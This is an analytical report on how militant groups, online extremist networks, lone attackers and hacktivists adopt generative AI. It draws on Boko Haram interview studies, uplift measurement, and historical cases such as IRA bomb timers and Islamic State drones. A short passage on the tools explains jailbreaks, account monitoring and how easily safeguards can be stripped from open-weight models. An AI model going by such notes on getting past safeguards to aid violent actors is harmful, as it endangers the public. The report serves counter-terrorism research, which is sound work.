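# How decentralized non-state actors adopt generative AI for influence and sabotage

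## Who the actors are, and what adoption and uplift mean

Decentralized non-state actors are people, cells, networks and loosely linked armed groups that act for a political cause without taking orders from a state or a single headquarters. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Since ChatGPT made it available to ordinary internet users in 2022, militants, extremists and politically motivated hackers have used it to make propaganda, plan attacks and break into computer systems. Their aims include violence against people, sabotage, and influence, including influence operations. Sabotage is the deliberate damage or disruption of property, infrastructure or computer systems. Influence operations are deceptive efforts to shape what people believe or do, and they usually hide who is behind them. Researchers agree that all this happens but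 disagree about how fast it has grown and how much difference it makes.

David Wells, a former head of research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, surveyed the known cases in September 2025 and concluded in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* that adoption had "remained largely ad hoc and experimental". Ten months later Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that emerged in Nigeria in the early 2000s. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, and they described AI as a working part of military operations. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying that the group's use of AI had been "faster, more extensive, and more systematic than I thought".

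The available evidence changed between Wells's work and Juelich's. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates her interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Until then, outsiders had mostly inferred militant AI use from traces on forums and Telegram channels, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Such traces are good evidence of propaganda but reveal little about what a commander asks a chatbot in a camp. The spread of the technology in the months between cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the use Juelich's interviewees described dates from 2024, before Wells wrote, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The two researchers also looked at different populations. Wells studied terrorists and violent extremists in general, while Juelich studied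 one movement with a reputation for adapting quickly.

Wells and Juelich disagree less than the headlines suggest about whether AI has made anyone more dangerous. Wells found no public case in which AI supplied something that would have been hard to get by other means. Juelich's interviewees described practical gains, such as better-coordinated attacks, but her study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities.

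### Four kinds of actor

"Terrorist" is too narrow a word for everyone involved. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the industry-led Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, Saltman and Gilmour (2025) use the term "violent non-state actors" and point out that governments do not list every violent extremist group. But that term still excludes a hacker who takes down a ministry's website and hurts nobody. Four kinds of actor matter here. They differ from states, hired influence firms and criminal businesses in where their direction comes from. A state has a chain of command, an influence firm has a client, and a criminal business seeks profit.

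Armed groups with regional affiliates have fighters, commanders and money, and they usually control some territory. The main example is Islamic State, the jihadist organization that once ruled parts of Iraq and Syria. Its branches include Islamic State Khorasan Province, based in Afghanistan, and Islamic State West Africa Province, one of Boko Haram's two main factions. Of the actors covered here, such a group is the most like a state, because it can order people to learn a tool, buy them laptops and decide who gets access. But it has no research laboratories or lawful suppliers. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist organizations will depend overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools and hardly at all on advanced systems of their own. Criminal gangs may also have ranks and guns, but they exist to make money, which armed groups raise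 to fund a war. How decentralized Islamic State is remains arguable, since Juelich's study describes it as running its provinces like one integrated network. This report includes the affiliates because they recruit and fight locally and carried on after the centre lost its territory.

Leaderless online networks have no formal members. People gather on forums, messaging channels and social media, where they share enemies and in-jokes and pass along images and slogans. Much of the European far right works this way online. So do Islamic State's online sympathizers, who, as Wells notes, produced most of the AI-made material in its favour, while official accounts produced little. Nobody can order such a network to adopt a tool or stop using it, whereas an influence firm, which may post nearly identical pictures, works to a brief and stops when its contract ends.

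Lone attackers and small cells plan violence or sabotage without outside orders. Wells cites a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who carried out a stabbing at a school in May 2025 after using generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare the attack. An attacker like this has no trainer, budget or colleague to consult, so an AI tool that answers questions could in principle matter more to them than to an intelligence service with its own specialists. Lone attackers also get little practice because they usually act only once, whereas a fraudster can try a new trick on a hundred victims and keep whatever earns money.

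Hacktivists break into or disrupt computer systems for a political cause. They deface websites, flood them with traffic until they fail, and leak stolen files. Criminals and state hackers use some of the same methods for different ends. A criminal who locks a company's files wants a ransom, and a state's spies generally want to go unnoticed. Hacktivists want an audience, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the damage, so their own announcements are weak evidence of it.

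Real cases often cross these lines. Armed groups kidnap and extort to raise money, and some have working relationships with organized criminals. A lone attacker may have spent a year in an online network before acting. An intelligence service can invent a group of volunteer hackers, or pay a firm whose posts then draw in sincere believers who don't know who is paying. Motive can also be unclear. Wells doubts whether at least two of the three violent incidents on his list count as terrorism. The useful test is who gave the orders and what the act was for. If a state turns out to have directed a "hacktivist" break-in, the case is evidence about that state and a poor guide to what volunteers can do with a chatbot.

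### The tools

A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools, such as running code or operating a web browser. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, identify the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. An attacker who uses a chatbot still has to carry out its advice and may do it badly, while an agent can do the work itself if the work happens on a computer. Agents should therefore change hacking sooner than bomb-making, where somebody still has to handle the materials.

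Companies use several layers of safeguards to try to stop their systems from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Filters check what users type and what the model produces. Staff and software monitor accounts for signs of misuse and close the ones they catch. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should refuse. A successful jailbreak gets past the refusal but not necessarily the monitoring, because the conversation remains on the company's servers, where an investigator may find it later.

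The developer of an open-weight model has no such record to find. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Bengio and colleagues describe the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove, and put the models' abilities 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced systems. On that estimate, if a company refuses a dangerous request today, a comparable ability will be available without monitoring within about a year. An essay in War on the Rocks, by a co-founder of a firm that sells safety services to AI companies, predicts that these models will be "catnip for violent non-state actors". The prediction is reasonable, although the author has a declared commercial interest. So far, though, former members of Boko Haram, the best-documented group, have mostly named company-run chatbots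 as the tools it used, some of them on paid subscriptions.

### Adoption, uplift and impact

Much of the quarrel over militant AI comes from running three different things together.

Adoption is regular use of a tool for a purpose, rather than trying it once. In March and May 2024 Islamic State Khorasan Province claimed attacks through AI-generated news bulletins, which drew considerable press attention. According to Wells the format never became an established method, so this was a trial rather than adoption. A unit whose job is to put commanders' questions to a chatbot every week has adopted the tool, whether or not the answers are good.

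Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the best tool it would otherwise have used. For a task that either succeeds or fails, it is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with the next best tool

Suppose someone who cooks every evening now asks a chatbot for every recipe instead of using cookbooks, and would be annoyed to lose it. If 95 of every 100 dinners came out well with the cookbooks and 96 do with the chatbot, adoption is total but uplift is one percentage point. A second cook uses the same chatbot just as much, but has no cookbook, no internet search and nobody to ask, and used to manage 60 good dinners in 100. If this cook also reaches 96, the uplift is 36 points, because the alternative to the chatbot was worse.

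This is why counting the militants who use AI cannot show how dangerous it has made them, and why the answer may differ between a cell in a European city with a fast connection and a fighter in the bush. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run experiments on this question, usually by giving one group of volunteers an AI model and denying it to another. The experts stressed that measured uplift is relative to what the second group may use, which is a basic internet search in some studies and includes human experts in others. Skill also matters. One interviewee expected little uplift for a complete novice and possibly much more for the same person after six months of practice.

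The tool used for comparison also improves over time. Suppose an attacker succeeds 20 times in 100 with a search engine and 30 times with a chatbot, an uplift of 10 points. A few years later, the search engine has AI built in, and the attacker succeeds 35 times with it and 40 times with the newest chatbot. Measured uplift has halved to 5 points, even though the attacker can now succeed twice as often as with the original search engine. One of Paskov's experts called this a "boiling frog" problem. To avoid it, "next best tool" here means the best one without generative AI, which keeps the baseline fixed.

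*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it, rather than by subtracting. The two methods can rank gains differently. Going from 1 success in 100 to 5 is a fivefold gain but only 4 percentage points, while going from 50 to 90 is less than a twofold gain but 40 percentage points. If the user could not succeed at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability. The ratio is good at detecting when someone has gone from helpless to barely competent, a change that looks tiny by subtraction if the new chance of success is one in a thousand. Subtraction is better for estimating how many more attacks will succeed, which is the question in dispute here.

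ASIS International uses "uplift" more loosely, to mean better capabilities or outcomes without much greater resources, and concludes that the Boko Haram accounts indicate it. The interviews include reports of better outcomes, but they do not show what the same fighters would have achieved over the same months with manuals, experienced comrades and trial and error, which is needed to measure what AI added. In 2025, Saltman and Gilmour asked for research comparing extremist use of AI with similar activity carried out with other tools, but such comparisons are still scarce.

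Impact is the harm or other change an attack causes, such as people hurt, systems knocked out or minds changed. It can differ from uplift because the police may break up a plot that AI improved, or an attacker may use AI throughout and do exactly the harm they would have done anyway. Impact also depends on how many attacks are attempted. For example, hacktivists might attempt 100 break-ins a year and succeed in 10. If AI raises their success rate from 10% to 12%, an uplift of two percentage points, and makes each attempt so much quicker that they now attempt 200, they succeed 24 times. Of the 14 extra break-ins, 2 come from the better odds on the original 100 attempts and 12 from the additional attempts.

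*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that AI improves the efficiency, accessibility and scale of some terrorist activity, but finds limited evidence that it greatly enhances operational capability. Even if both points are true, harm could still grow if groups had been limited by time and labour. Greater efficiency would change very little if they instead lacked willing attackers or places to strike unobserved.

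Even when analysts agree on the terms, they disagree on four questions. Do AI skills spread between groups, or does each group have to develop them alone? Does AI-made propaganda reach and influence people whom older propaganda did not? Do individuals and small cells who consult AI succeed in their attacks more often than they would have with a search engine and a manual? And can amateurs use AI to damage systems they could not have hacked before?

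## How militant groups took up earlier technologies

Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied why some militant groups master a new weapon or technique while others ignore it or fail at it. Their evidence comes mostly from bombs, rockets and suicide attacks, so it cannot settle what a group will do with a language model, but it does support predictions specific enough to test.

### How a group learns

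*Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 study by Brian Jackson and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, is one of the fullest accounts. It applies management research on how companies learn to five militant groups, and draws on published histories and interviews with people who had dealt with the groups directly, including police and intelligence officers. The study covers five groups: Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement; Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in Southeast Asia; Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult; the Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland; and the radical environmentalists who act under the names Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front.

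Organizational learning, on this account, has four parts. A group acquires knowledge, interprets what it means and whether it is useful, distributes it to the members who need it, and stores it so that it survives the loss of any one person. The IRA's homemade mortars involved all four. The group reportedly acquired the basic designs from military reference books. Shells from its first mortars landed on houses and schools, many failed to explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the crew. The crews could interpret some of these failures themselves and improve how they used the weapon, but only the group's engineers could work out why it was failing, so news of each failure had to reach the engineers and better designs had to travel back. At first only a few people had the expertise, but over the years the organization as a whole acquired it, and the group eventually fired mortars at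 the prime minister's residence in Downing Street.

A break anywhere in this chain stops the learning. If crews cannot safely talk to engineers, the same mistake recurs, and if the one person who understands the weapon goes to prison, the group has to start again. Secrecy makes this worse, because the police might intercept any message that spreads knowledge. Jackson's team picked groups known for innovation, so the book is a better guide to how good learners work than to how common they are.

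The team also distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and hand over, from tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Hezbollah learned this difference in the 1990s, when its state sponsors supplied anti-tank missiles along with training suited to a regular army that could defend itself against a counterattack. Hezbollah's small teams could not, so they had to develop their own way of using the missiles. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientific literature and contacts in Russia, but its biological weapons programme largely failed. Jackson and colleagues attributed this partly to the cult's decision to teach itself instead of seeking out people with hands-on experience.

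Michael Kenney, who studies how illicit organizations learn, disputed the common view that terrorists could train online and do without camps. *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) distinguishes *techne*, abstract technical knowledge, from *mētis*, the practical knowledge that comes from experience. Web pages and manuals are full of techne. But somebody can memorize the instructions for reversing a car with a trailer and still jack-knife it on the first attempt, and an attacker who makes a mistake in a bomb plot may not get another chance.

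### Which groups adopt: the case of suicide bombing

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz used suicide bombing to study why one group takes up a method and a similar group does not. The tactic suits this question because it costs little money but requires a group to reorganize extensively. Training usually teaches fighters to evade capture and withstand interrogation, which a suicide attacker does not need. Recruiters must look for different people, and members who built their standing on other kinds of attack may lose it.

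Robert Pape, another political scientist, had attributed suicide bombing to foreign occupation, but he had studied only campaigns that used it. Horowitz compared adopters with non-adopters in a dataset of 233 groups, 41 of which took up the tactic. With the non-adopters included, occupation probably did not predict adoption. Groups with links to others that already used the tactic were more likely to adopt it. Very young religious groups were also likely to adopt it, and the probability dropped sharply with age.

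Horowitz distinguishes two ways a method spreads between groups. In direct diffusion, people from one group physically train with another, as when Hezbollah taught Hamas members whom Israel had expelled to Lebanon in 1992. In indirect diffusion, or emulation, a group hears what another has done and models its own attacks on it, without needing any contact with that group. Hamas did this after reports of the suicide vest that the Tamil Tigers had created in Sri Lanka. Polo (2020), in *How Terrorism Spreads*, makes the related argument that ethnic and ethnoreligious groups choose tactics in response to what similar groups elsewhere are doing as well as conditions at home.

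In the mid-1990s, al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, and anybody could read about Hezbollah's 1983 suicide bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Al-Qaeda could have copied the idea, but Osama bin Laden also wanted the tacit knowledge, so he sent commanders and operatives to learn from Hezbollah in person, despite deep theological differences between the two groups. They brought back knowledge used in the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in East Africa.

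The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) compares older militant groups to successful businesses stuck in their routines. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque separatists of ETA were among the leading groups of the 1970s, but none adopted suicide bombing when it appeared. Only Fatah, a part of the Palestinian organization, ever did, almost two decades late.

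The finding about age is weaker than the one about ties. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), the political scientists Gilli and Gilli reworked Horowitz's analysis and argued that groups take up suicide bombing when they face a technologically superior enemy, whatever their capacity to reorganize. Horowitz replied, and Gilli and Gilli restated the main problem, which is how he measured age, in *Authors' Response* (2015). Horowitz subtracted the year a group was founded from 2006, whether or not the group still existed by then. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year gets an age of 23, while a group that formed in 2005 and lasted a year gets an age of 1, though neither had time to grow a bureaucracy. And 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown the world what suicide attacks could do, so a low age in this dataset may mean little more than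 that a group was founded when suicide bombing was already well known.

Horowitz replied that his theory is about whether a group began before or after suicide bombing first appeared in the early 1980s. Gilli and Gilli answered that a late start could just as well measure how many examples a group had seen to copy. They also pointed out that Horowitz assumed every group wanted to adopt the tactic, so that any group that didn't must have been unable to. When they added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, the effect of age was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in 7 of 9 models. That measure is crude, since suicide bombers mostly strike fixed targets such as police stations. Still, Horowitz has not shown that old groups are too rigid to change. Gilli and Gilli directed their criticism at that claim and largely did not dispute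 the role of personal ties, which case histories such as al-Qaeda's support.

### Two checklists

Other researchers have asked what makes a tool attractive. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman use the acronym MURDEROUS for the qualities of a terrorist's ideal weapon: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable (easy to carry), destructive, enjoyable to use, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism and security, proposed a similar list for technologies in *Power to the People* (2020): accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to transport and conceal, effective, useful for several purposes, mature, commercially available and customizable. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke, who summarize the theory in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, add that the technologies Cronin has in mind come in clusters that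 reinforce one another.

Cronin's historical examples include dynamite, and a War on the Rocks review of the book concludes that diffusion mattered as much as invention. Militants take up a weapon once factories make so much of it that some reaches people it was not meant for.

Neither checklist has been empirically validated. That would require scoring a large number of tools, including ones militants ignored, and seeing whether the scores predicted uptake. Without the ignored tools, the lists may simply describe whatever militants happened to choose, which is the weakness Horowitz saw in Pape's work. The lists also don't weight their criteria. A company-run chatbot is obtainable, uncomplicated and multi-purpose, but it does badly on "undetectable" because its records may lead the police to the user. Without weights, it is unclear whether the three strengths outweigh that weakness.

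### The IRA's parking timer

In 1975 Patrick Ryan, a Catholic priest who looked after Libyan money for the IRA in Swiss bank accounts, saw a clockwork timer in a Geneva shop window. It was about the size of a key ring, and motorists carried it to remind them when their parking meter would run out. *The IRA priest and his Swiss connection* (Hirschi, 2025) reports that Ryan took dozens home and persuaded the leadership that they would help bombers who had to work under stress and get away alive. The IRA's engineering department adapted the timer, which was legal to buy, and Ryan imported another 950 within six months. In a 1989 interview, Ryan put the total at about 900, and the interviewer gave the price as ten francs each (transcript, National Archives of Ireland, 1989).

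Swiss authorities arrested Ryan in July 1976, released him ten days later and banned him from the country. By then the timers were in Ireland. Investigators found hundreds of fragments of them after the Warrenpoint ambush of 1979, which killed 18 British soldiers. Hirschi also says a Swiss timing device was used in the 1984 bombing of the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Margaret Thatcher was staying. Gartin (2024), reviewing a biography of Ryan, describes the Brighton timer as a digital descendant of the clockwork one.

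The IRA got the idea from a consumer product, through one well-travelled supporter, and didn't need another militant group to teach it. Adoption faced few barriers because the timer was cheap and replaced a single component in something the group already knew how to make. The organization also had engineers to adapt the timer and bombmakers who could build it into a standard unit for everyone else. A lone bomber who found the same timer would have had neither.

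The timer's benefit is harder to measure than its spread. RAND notes that, early on, the IRA's own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. According to The Independent's *IRA 'own goals'*, about 120 members died in premature explosions or accidental shootings during the conflict, and safety features that the group learned to build into its bombs in the late 1970s dramatically reduced such deaths. But the bombmakers were making several improvements at the time, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to Ryan's purchase.

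### Islamic State's drones

Broekaert and Clarke describe militant groups' adoption of a technology as a curve with four phases. Early experiments go badly. Then the group tinkers while manufacturers improve the product. Eventually something works, and use rises steeply. Finally, the group's enemies find countermeasures, and each side keeps adjusting to the other.

Islamic State's use of commercial drones in Iraq and Syria fits this fairly well. Its fighters first used them mainly to film and observe. In October 2016 a drone that Kurdish fighters had brought down exploded and killed two of them, and in January 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the group announced a dedicated drone unit. By then it was using drones to drop explosives and to watch the enemy during artillery and vehicle bomb attacks, and it put the footage at the centre of its propaganda. The researchers Yannick Veilleux-Lepage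 and Emil Archambault, whose work Broekaert and Clarke summarize, stress that the group did this without a state sponsor. Its opponents responded with jamming and with air strikes on the people and workshops behind the programme.

Islamic State learned to use drones mostly from its own fighters. Among jihadists, Broekaert and Clarke write, a new technique often starts on the battlefield or with supporters, and the organization turns it into official guidance only after it has worked. Propaganda films then show the technique to anyone who watches them. This kind of emulation is quick, but a film of a successful strike leaves out the failures that came before it. Other militants have also taken an interest in drones. CSIS reports that Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based group, used one in 2023 to carry a member into Punjab, which is quite a different use and may not have been influenced by Islamic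 State.

Anyone could buy hobby drones, so access alone does not explain why Islamic State went so much further with them than other groups did. Territory probably explains more. The RAND researchers saw a dividing line between groups with a haven in which to experiment and groups without one, and Islamic State held the whole city of Mosul. It also had skilled engineers, who had spent years making vehicle bombs deadlier by trial and error. Broekaert and Clarke write that the quality of those bombs fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers were dead.

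### Cryptocurrency, the tool that lagged

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send to one another without a bank. It fits Cronin's list well because it is accessible, easy to move and conceal, and on sale to anyone with a phone. Analysts expected militants to adopt it, and some sympathizers encouraged them to. In 2015 an American court sentenced Ali Shukri Amin, a teenager from Virginia, to more than 11 years in prison for supporting Islamic State, in part by explaining on Twitter how to send the group bitcoin, the best-known cryptocurrency. Although this explicit knowledge was freely available within a year or so of the group's rise, militant groups continued to rely chiefly on cash, extortion and hawala, a network of brokers who move money on trust.

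The armed wing of Hamas made one of the most public attempts when it began asking supporters for bitcoin in early 2019, assuring them that nobody could trace their donations. But bitcoin keeps a permanent public record of every transaction. American investigators followed that record, and in August 2020 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized accounts connected with fundraising by Hamas's armed wing and al-Qaeda, as well as a scam with links to Islamic State. In April 2023 the Hamas wing asked supporters to stop sending bitcoin, citing donors' safety.

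Militants learned about cryptocurrency from sympathizers and from its ordinary users, much as the IRA learned about the timer from a shop. CSIS observes that terrorist groups have usually borrowed their financial methods from organized crime and smuggling. They held back from cryptocurrency partly because of the risk of exposure and partly because they had little need for it. Fighters and arms dealers in most war zones want cash, so somebody has to convert the coins, which may lose value in the meantime. Hawala already met the need. The comparison has limits, because seizures reveal only the money that investigators found and some groups do take cryptocurrency today. But uptake lagged well behind availability, and whether an old method still works matters at least as much to adoption as the new tool's features.

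### Learning without a hierarchy

Unlike the IRA and Islamic State, most of the actors in this report cannot order people to build things. The radical environmentalists in the RAND study are the nearest older equivalent to today's leaderless online networks. They had no training camps and hardly any organization. Anyone who agreed with the cause could read a manual online, act, and claim the attack under a shared name. They used vandalism, arson and other tactics that required very little tacit knowledge, which Jackson and colleagues consider a sensible fit for a movement that cannot train its members. Activists still adapted, moving on to suburban housing developments when sabotage in remote forests stopped drawing attention.

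Copying is easy without a hierarchy, perhaps easier than with one, because nobody has to approve it. Training is much harder, because tacit knowledge passes mostly face to face and people who know one another only by username rarely meet.

Leaderless networks also have worse quality control. On Christmas Eve 2000, Jemaah Islamiyah set 38 bombs, and almost half failed to go off. The group reviewed its operations to learn from such failures, and its later bombs were much more reliable. A leaderless network has nobody to organize these reviews, and the person who knows what went wrong is often in custody or dead. Members discuss failed attacks at length on the network's forums, but they usually rely on press reports.

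Decentralized groups also have trouble retaining what they learn. The IRA's South Armagh unit kept the same members for many years, made fewer mistakes than other units and lost fewer people to arrest. An online network can keep copies of a manual indefinitely, but the manual contains only what its author managed to write down.

Hierarchy alone does not fix these problems. Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, recalled that when the group was small, its members discussed every mistake that had led to an arrest, but that they largely stopped once it grew and split into sealed compartments. The IRA's central council gave local units considerable freedom, which led to some of the group's innovations. Close contact between people who can speak frankly about failure seems to matter more than hierarchy. A close-knit cell may therefore learn better than a large organization, and a forum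 with fifty thousand members may learn worse than either.

### Four predictions for generative AI

Cheap general-purpose tools should spread quickly. Ryan's timer went from a shop window to standard equipment within months, and a chatbot needs even less adapting because it works in ordinary language and costs little or nothing. Militants of all kinds should therefore pick up simple uses, such as drafting, translating and making pictures, without being taught. As with cryptocurrency, though, a group may try a chatbot and then stop using it if its present translator or search engine is good enough.

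Deeper skill with AI should spread through personal ties, so a group that uses AI for something difficult should usually have help from a trainer, a visiting expert or an allied group. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram mention trainers from other countries, which is consistent with this prediction. Evidence that isolated people with no such contacts were just as skilled would count against it.

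Militant groups probably prefer proven methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS, and a new device that fails wastes time and money and can hurt the group's reputation. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. This suggests that militants will use AI to do familiar things somewhat better and will be slow to depend on it in an operation. They have less reason for caution when planning, because asking a chatbot a question takes almost no time or money and a useless answer need not become known to rivals.

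Written advice is unlikely to replace practice. For the reasons Jackson and Kenney gave, someone who gets good instructions from a chatbot will probably still fumble the physical work. Of the four predictions, this one depends most on the technology of its time, because both were writing about documents, and readers cannot learn from a manual which step they got wrong. A chatbot can suggest the cause of a failure from a description or photograph, which is part of what an experienced comrade does. Since AI agents can do computer work themselves, the prediction should hold best for manual tasks. Evidence against it would be novices with a chatbot and no teacher beginning to match people who had trained.

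## The view that adoption is slow and adds little new capability

Sceptics about AI's value to militants draw on the history of earlier tools. If militants prefer proven methods and learn violence mostly by practice, a program that answers questions should matter less than public alarm suggests. Wells argues that adoption has been slow because militants have experimented with generative AI but seldom repeated or built on the experiments. In their CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect future effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, who monitor Islamic State's online channels, conclude that AI has sped up the group's propaganda and eased some planning without changing how it operates. All these writers accept that militants use AI, but hold that it has mostly made familiar activities cheaper and quicker.

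### Failure costs militants more than it costs companies

A company that tries a new tool and fails loses some money, but CSIS points out that a militant group that fails may expose its network, lose a safe haven, alienate supporters and invite retaliation. Experimenting is itself risky, because each experiment gives informers and surveillance another chance to detect the group. A group therefore has to ask whether a new method works better than a rifle or a car, which already kills people and attracts news coverage. Wells adds that groups in the regions worst affected by terrorism may find conditions favourable enough that they have no need to change their methods. He also suggests that militants may have reached the same conclusion as a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which found that 95% of generative AI pilot programmes had failed.

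The comparison with corporate pilot programmes is weak because a pilot usually has to fit into existing systems and earn back its cost, whereas asking a chatbot a question costs almost nothing. The fear of failure that keeps a group from trying an untested weapon may also encourage its commanders to check plans with a chatbot. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former Boko Haram fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner.

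### Information was rarely the main obstacle

Chatbots can help with reconnaissance, translation, target research and other attack preparation, but CSIS argues that much of this information was already online and that the main change is how quickly AI can organize it and tailor it to the user. Militants could study a site through maps, photographs and official websites long before 2022. On this argument, a chatbot saves hours of searching but adds little capability because the existing tools were already good. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, accepted in his 2025 report that generative AI could help terrorists prepare attacks. But he called the threat level "purely theoretical" without further evidence of its use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*.

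Attackers also need more than information. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience, gives the plan away or gets the logistics wrong. More ambitious operations require money, field experience and people who trust one another, none of which a chatbot supplies.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose an untrained attacker has an 80% chance of finding the right information, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 50% chance of keeping their nerve and a 40% chance of carrying out the physical work correctly. If the four are independent, the chance of success is their product:

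0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08

A chatbot that supplies perfect information raises the first figure to 1 and the product to 0.10, an increase of two percentage points, which is the most that better information alone can achieve. But if the chatbot also helps the attacker find and correct mistakes, raising the chance of doing the physical work correctly from 40% to 60%, the product becomes 0.15, almost double the original.

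The argument therefore depends on AI helping with little besides information. But CSIS itself says that AI can also help users work through problems and suggest ways around them. The general point that violence is difficult doesn't show how far this help carries over into physical skill, which requires evidence from experiments and cases.

Militants' conversations give the sceptics some support. On Islamic State's main chat server, Broekaert and Clarke found supporters discussing how chatbots might help with explosives, drones and cyberattacks. They saw more discussion of ideas than evidence that anyone had carried them out. But they read only the server's channels, not private chats or groups, where a competent plotter would be more likely to share results.

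### Affordances, real and false

Some sceptics base their argument on affordance theory. The psychologist James Gibson used "affordance" for what an environment offers a creature that lives in it. A tree can be a refuge from predators, a source of food or a lookout post, depending on who is using it. Applied to technology, the theory separates a tool's features from the actions a particular person can perform with it. A chatbot has the same features for everyone, but a trained engineer can use it to check a calculation, while a teenager who doesn't understand the calculation cannot tell whether the answer is sensible.

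A tool can have uses that its designers did not intend. The IRA, for example, made bombs with a parking timer whose makers had no such use in mind. This is a hidden affordance, a real use that few people notice. A false affordance is a use that a tool only seems to offer, because the user has misunderstood the tool, the tool does not work, or its design misleads people.

Chatbots can seem more capable than they are because they can state errors as fluently as facts. People who don't know enough to do a task unaided usually don't know enough to spot a bad answer either. Militants can also misjudge the technology itself. In June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of Islamic State Khorasan Province, told readers that AI offers knowledge of warfare "free from bias and manipulation". Broekaert and Clarke report that a detection tool flagged the passage as AI-written, and they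 thought the magazine's understanding of the technology was shallow. The magazine also suggested using AI to think up halal business ideas, such as a modest fashion label.

People may not use a technology for everything it makes possible. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) argue that whether people adopt a particular use depends mainly on whether it fits their group's norms and values, and whether they judge that its benefits outweigh its costs and risks, given their resources and goals. Two groups with the same software may therefore behave differently.

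The theory does not support the conclusion that AI will always be of little use, because what people can do with a tool changes as the tool and its users change. Models make fewer mistakes than they did when extremists first tried them, and users learn how to check answers. Limited internet access is also a weaker barrier than it looks, because a group needs only one connected person to ask its questions. In 2025 only about 13% of people in Chad were online, yet some members of Boko Haram, which also fights there, described using chatbots regularly.

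### Scarce attention, and two costs of synthetic propaganda

AI most obviously saves labour in propaganda, but sceptics doubt that this gives extremists much more influence. The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that an abundance of information creates a scarcity of attention. If 10 of every 1,000 posts on a platform are extremist and AI lets everyone post five times as much, the proportion is still 10 in 1,000, and readers have no more time to read. Readers also ignore, reinterpret or reject much of what they see. CSIS says that most propaganda fails, and that extremist organizations often undermine themselves through brutality and infighting.

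According to figures Wells cites, AI-made content accounted for only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. He found little sign of a surge in terrorist material online, and Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda and translation had enlarged audiences or improved recruitment. But researchers can miss AI-written text, so the 2% may be an undercount. Broekaert and Clarke also accept that even a handful of new or newly motivated supporters could have lethal consequences.

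Synthetic propaganda may also harm the group that makes it. Baele and Brace describe a "legitimacy hazard", in which an extremist who secretly uses AI to produce ideological work may lose authority if others find out. The risk is greatest for a cleric or theorist whose influence rests on learning and sincerity. Baele and Brace also describe "authenticity depletion", in which a group that relies too heavily on synthetic material comes to seem hollow, and supporters drift towards rivals who appear more genuine. This second danger grows with the volume of synthetic material and can affect even an anonymous forum that has no reputation for scholarship to lose.

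Islamic State's supporters have argued about whether they may use AI. After an AI-generated news bulletin in 2024, some objected that developers had trained such tools on unbelievers' data. Supporters blurred the artificial newsreader's face in later videos, apparently to respect a religious prohibition on making images of living beings. The June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan* article declared AI a personal religious duty. Broekaert and Clarke report that the magazine soon withdrew the declaration, which some researchers attribute to ridicule from other jihadists. It left the rest of the article in circulation and published another full bulletin on AI in the next issue. Religious objections seem to have changed how supporters used AI more than whether they used it.

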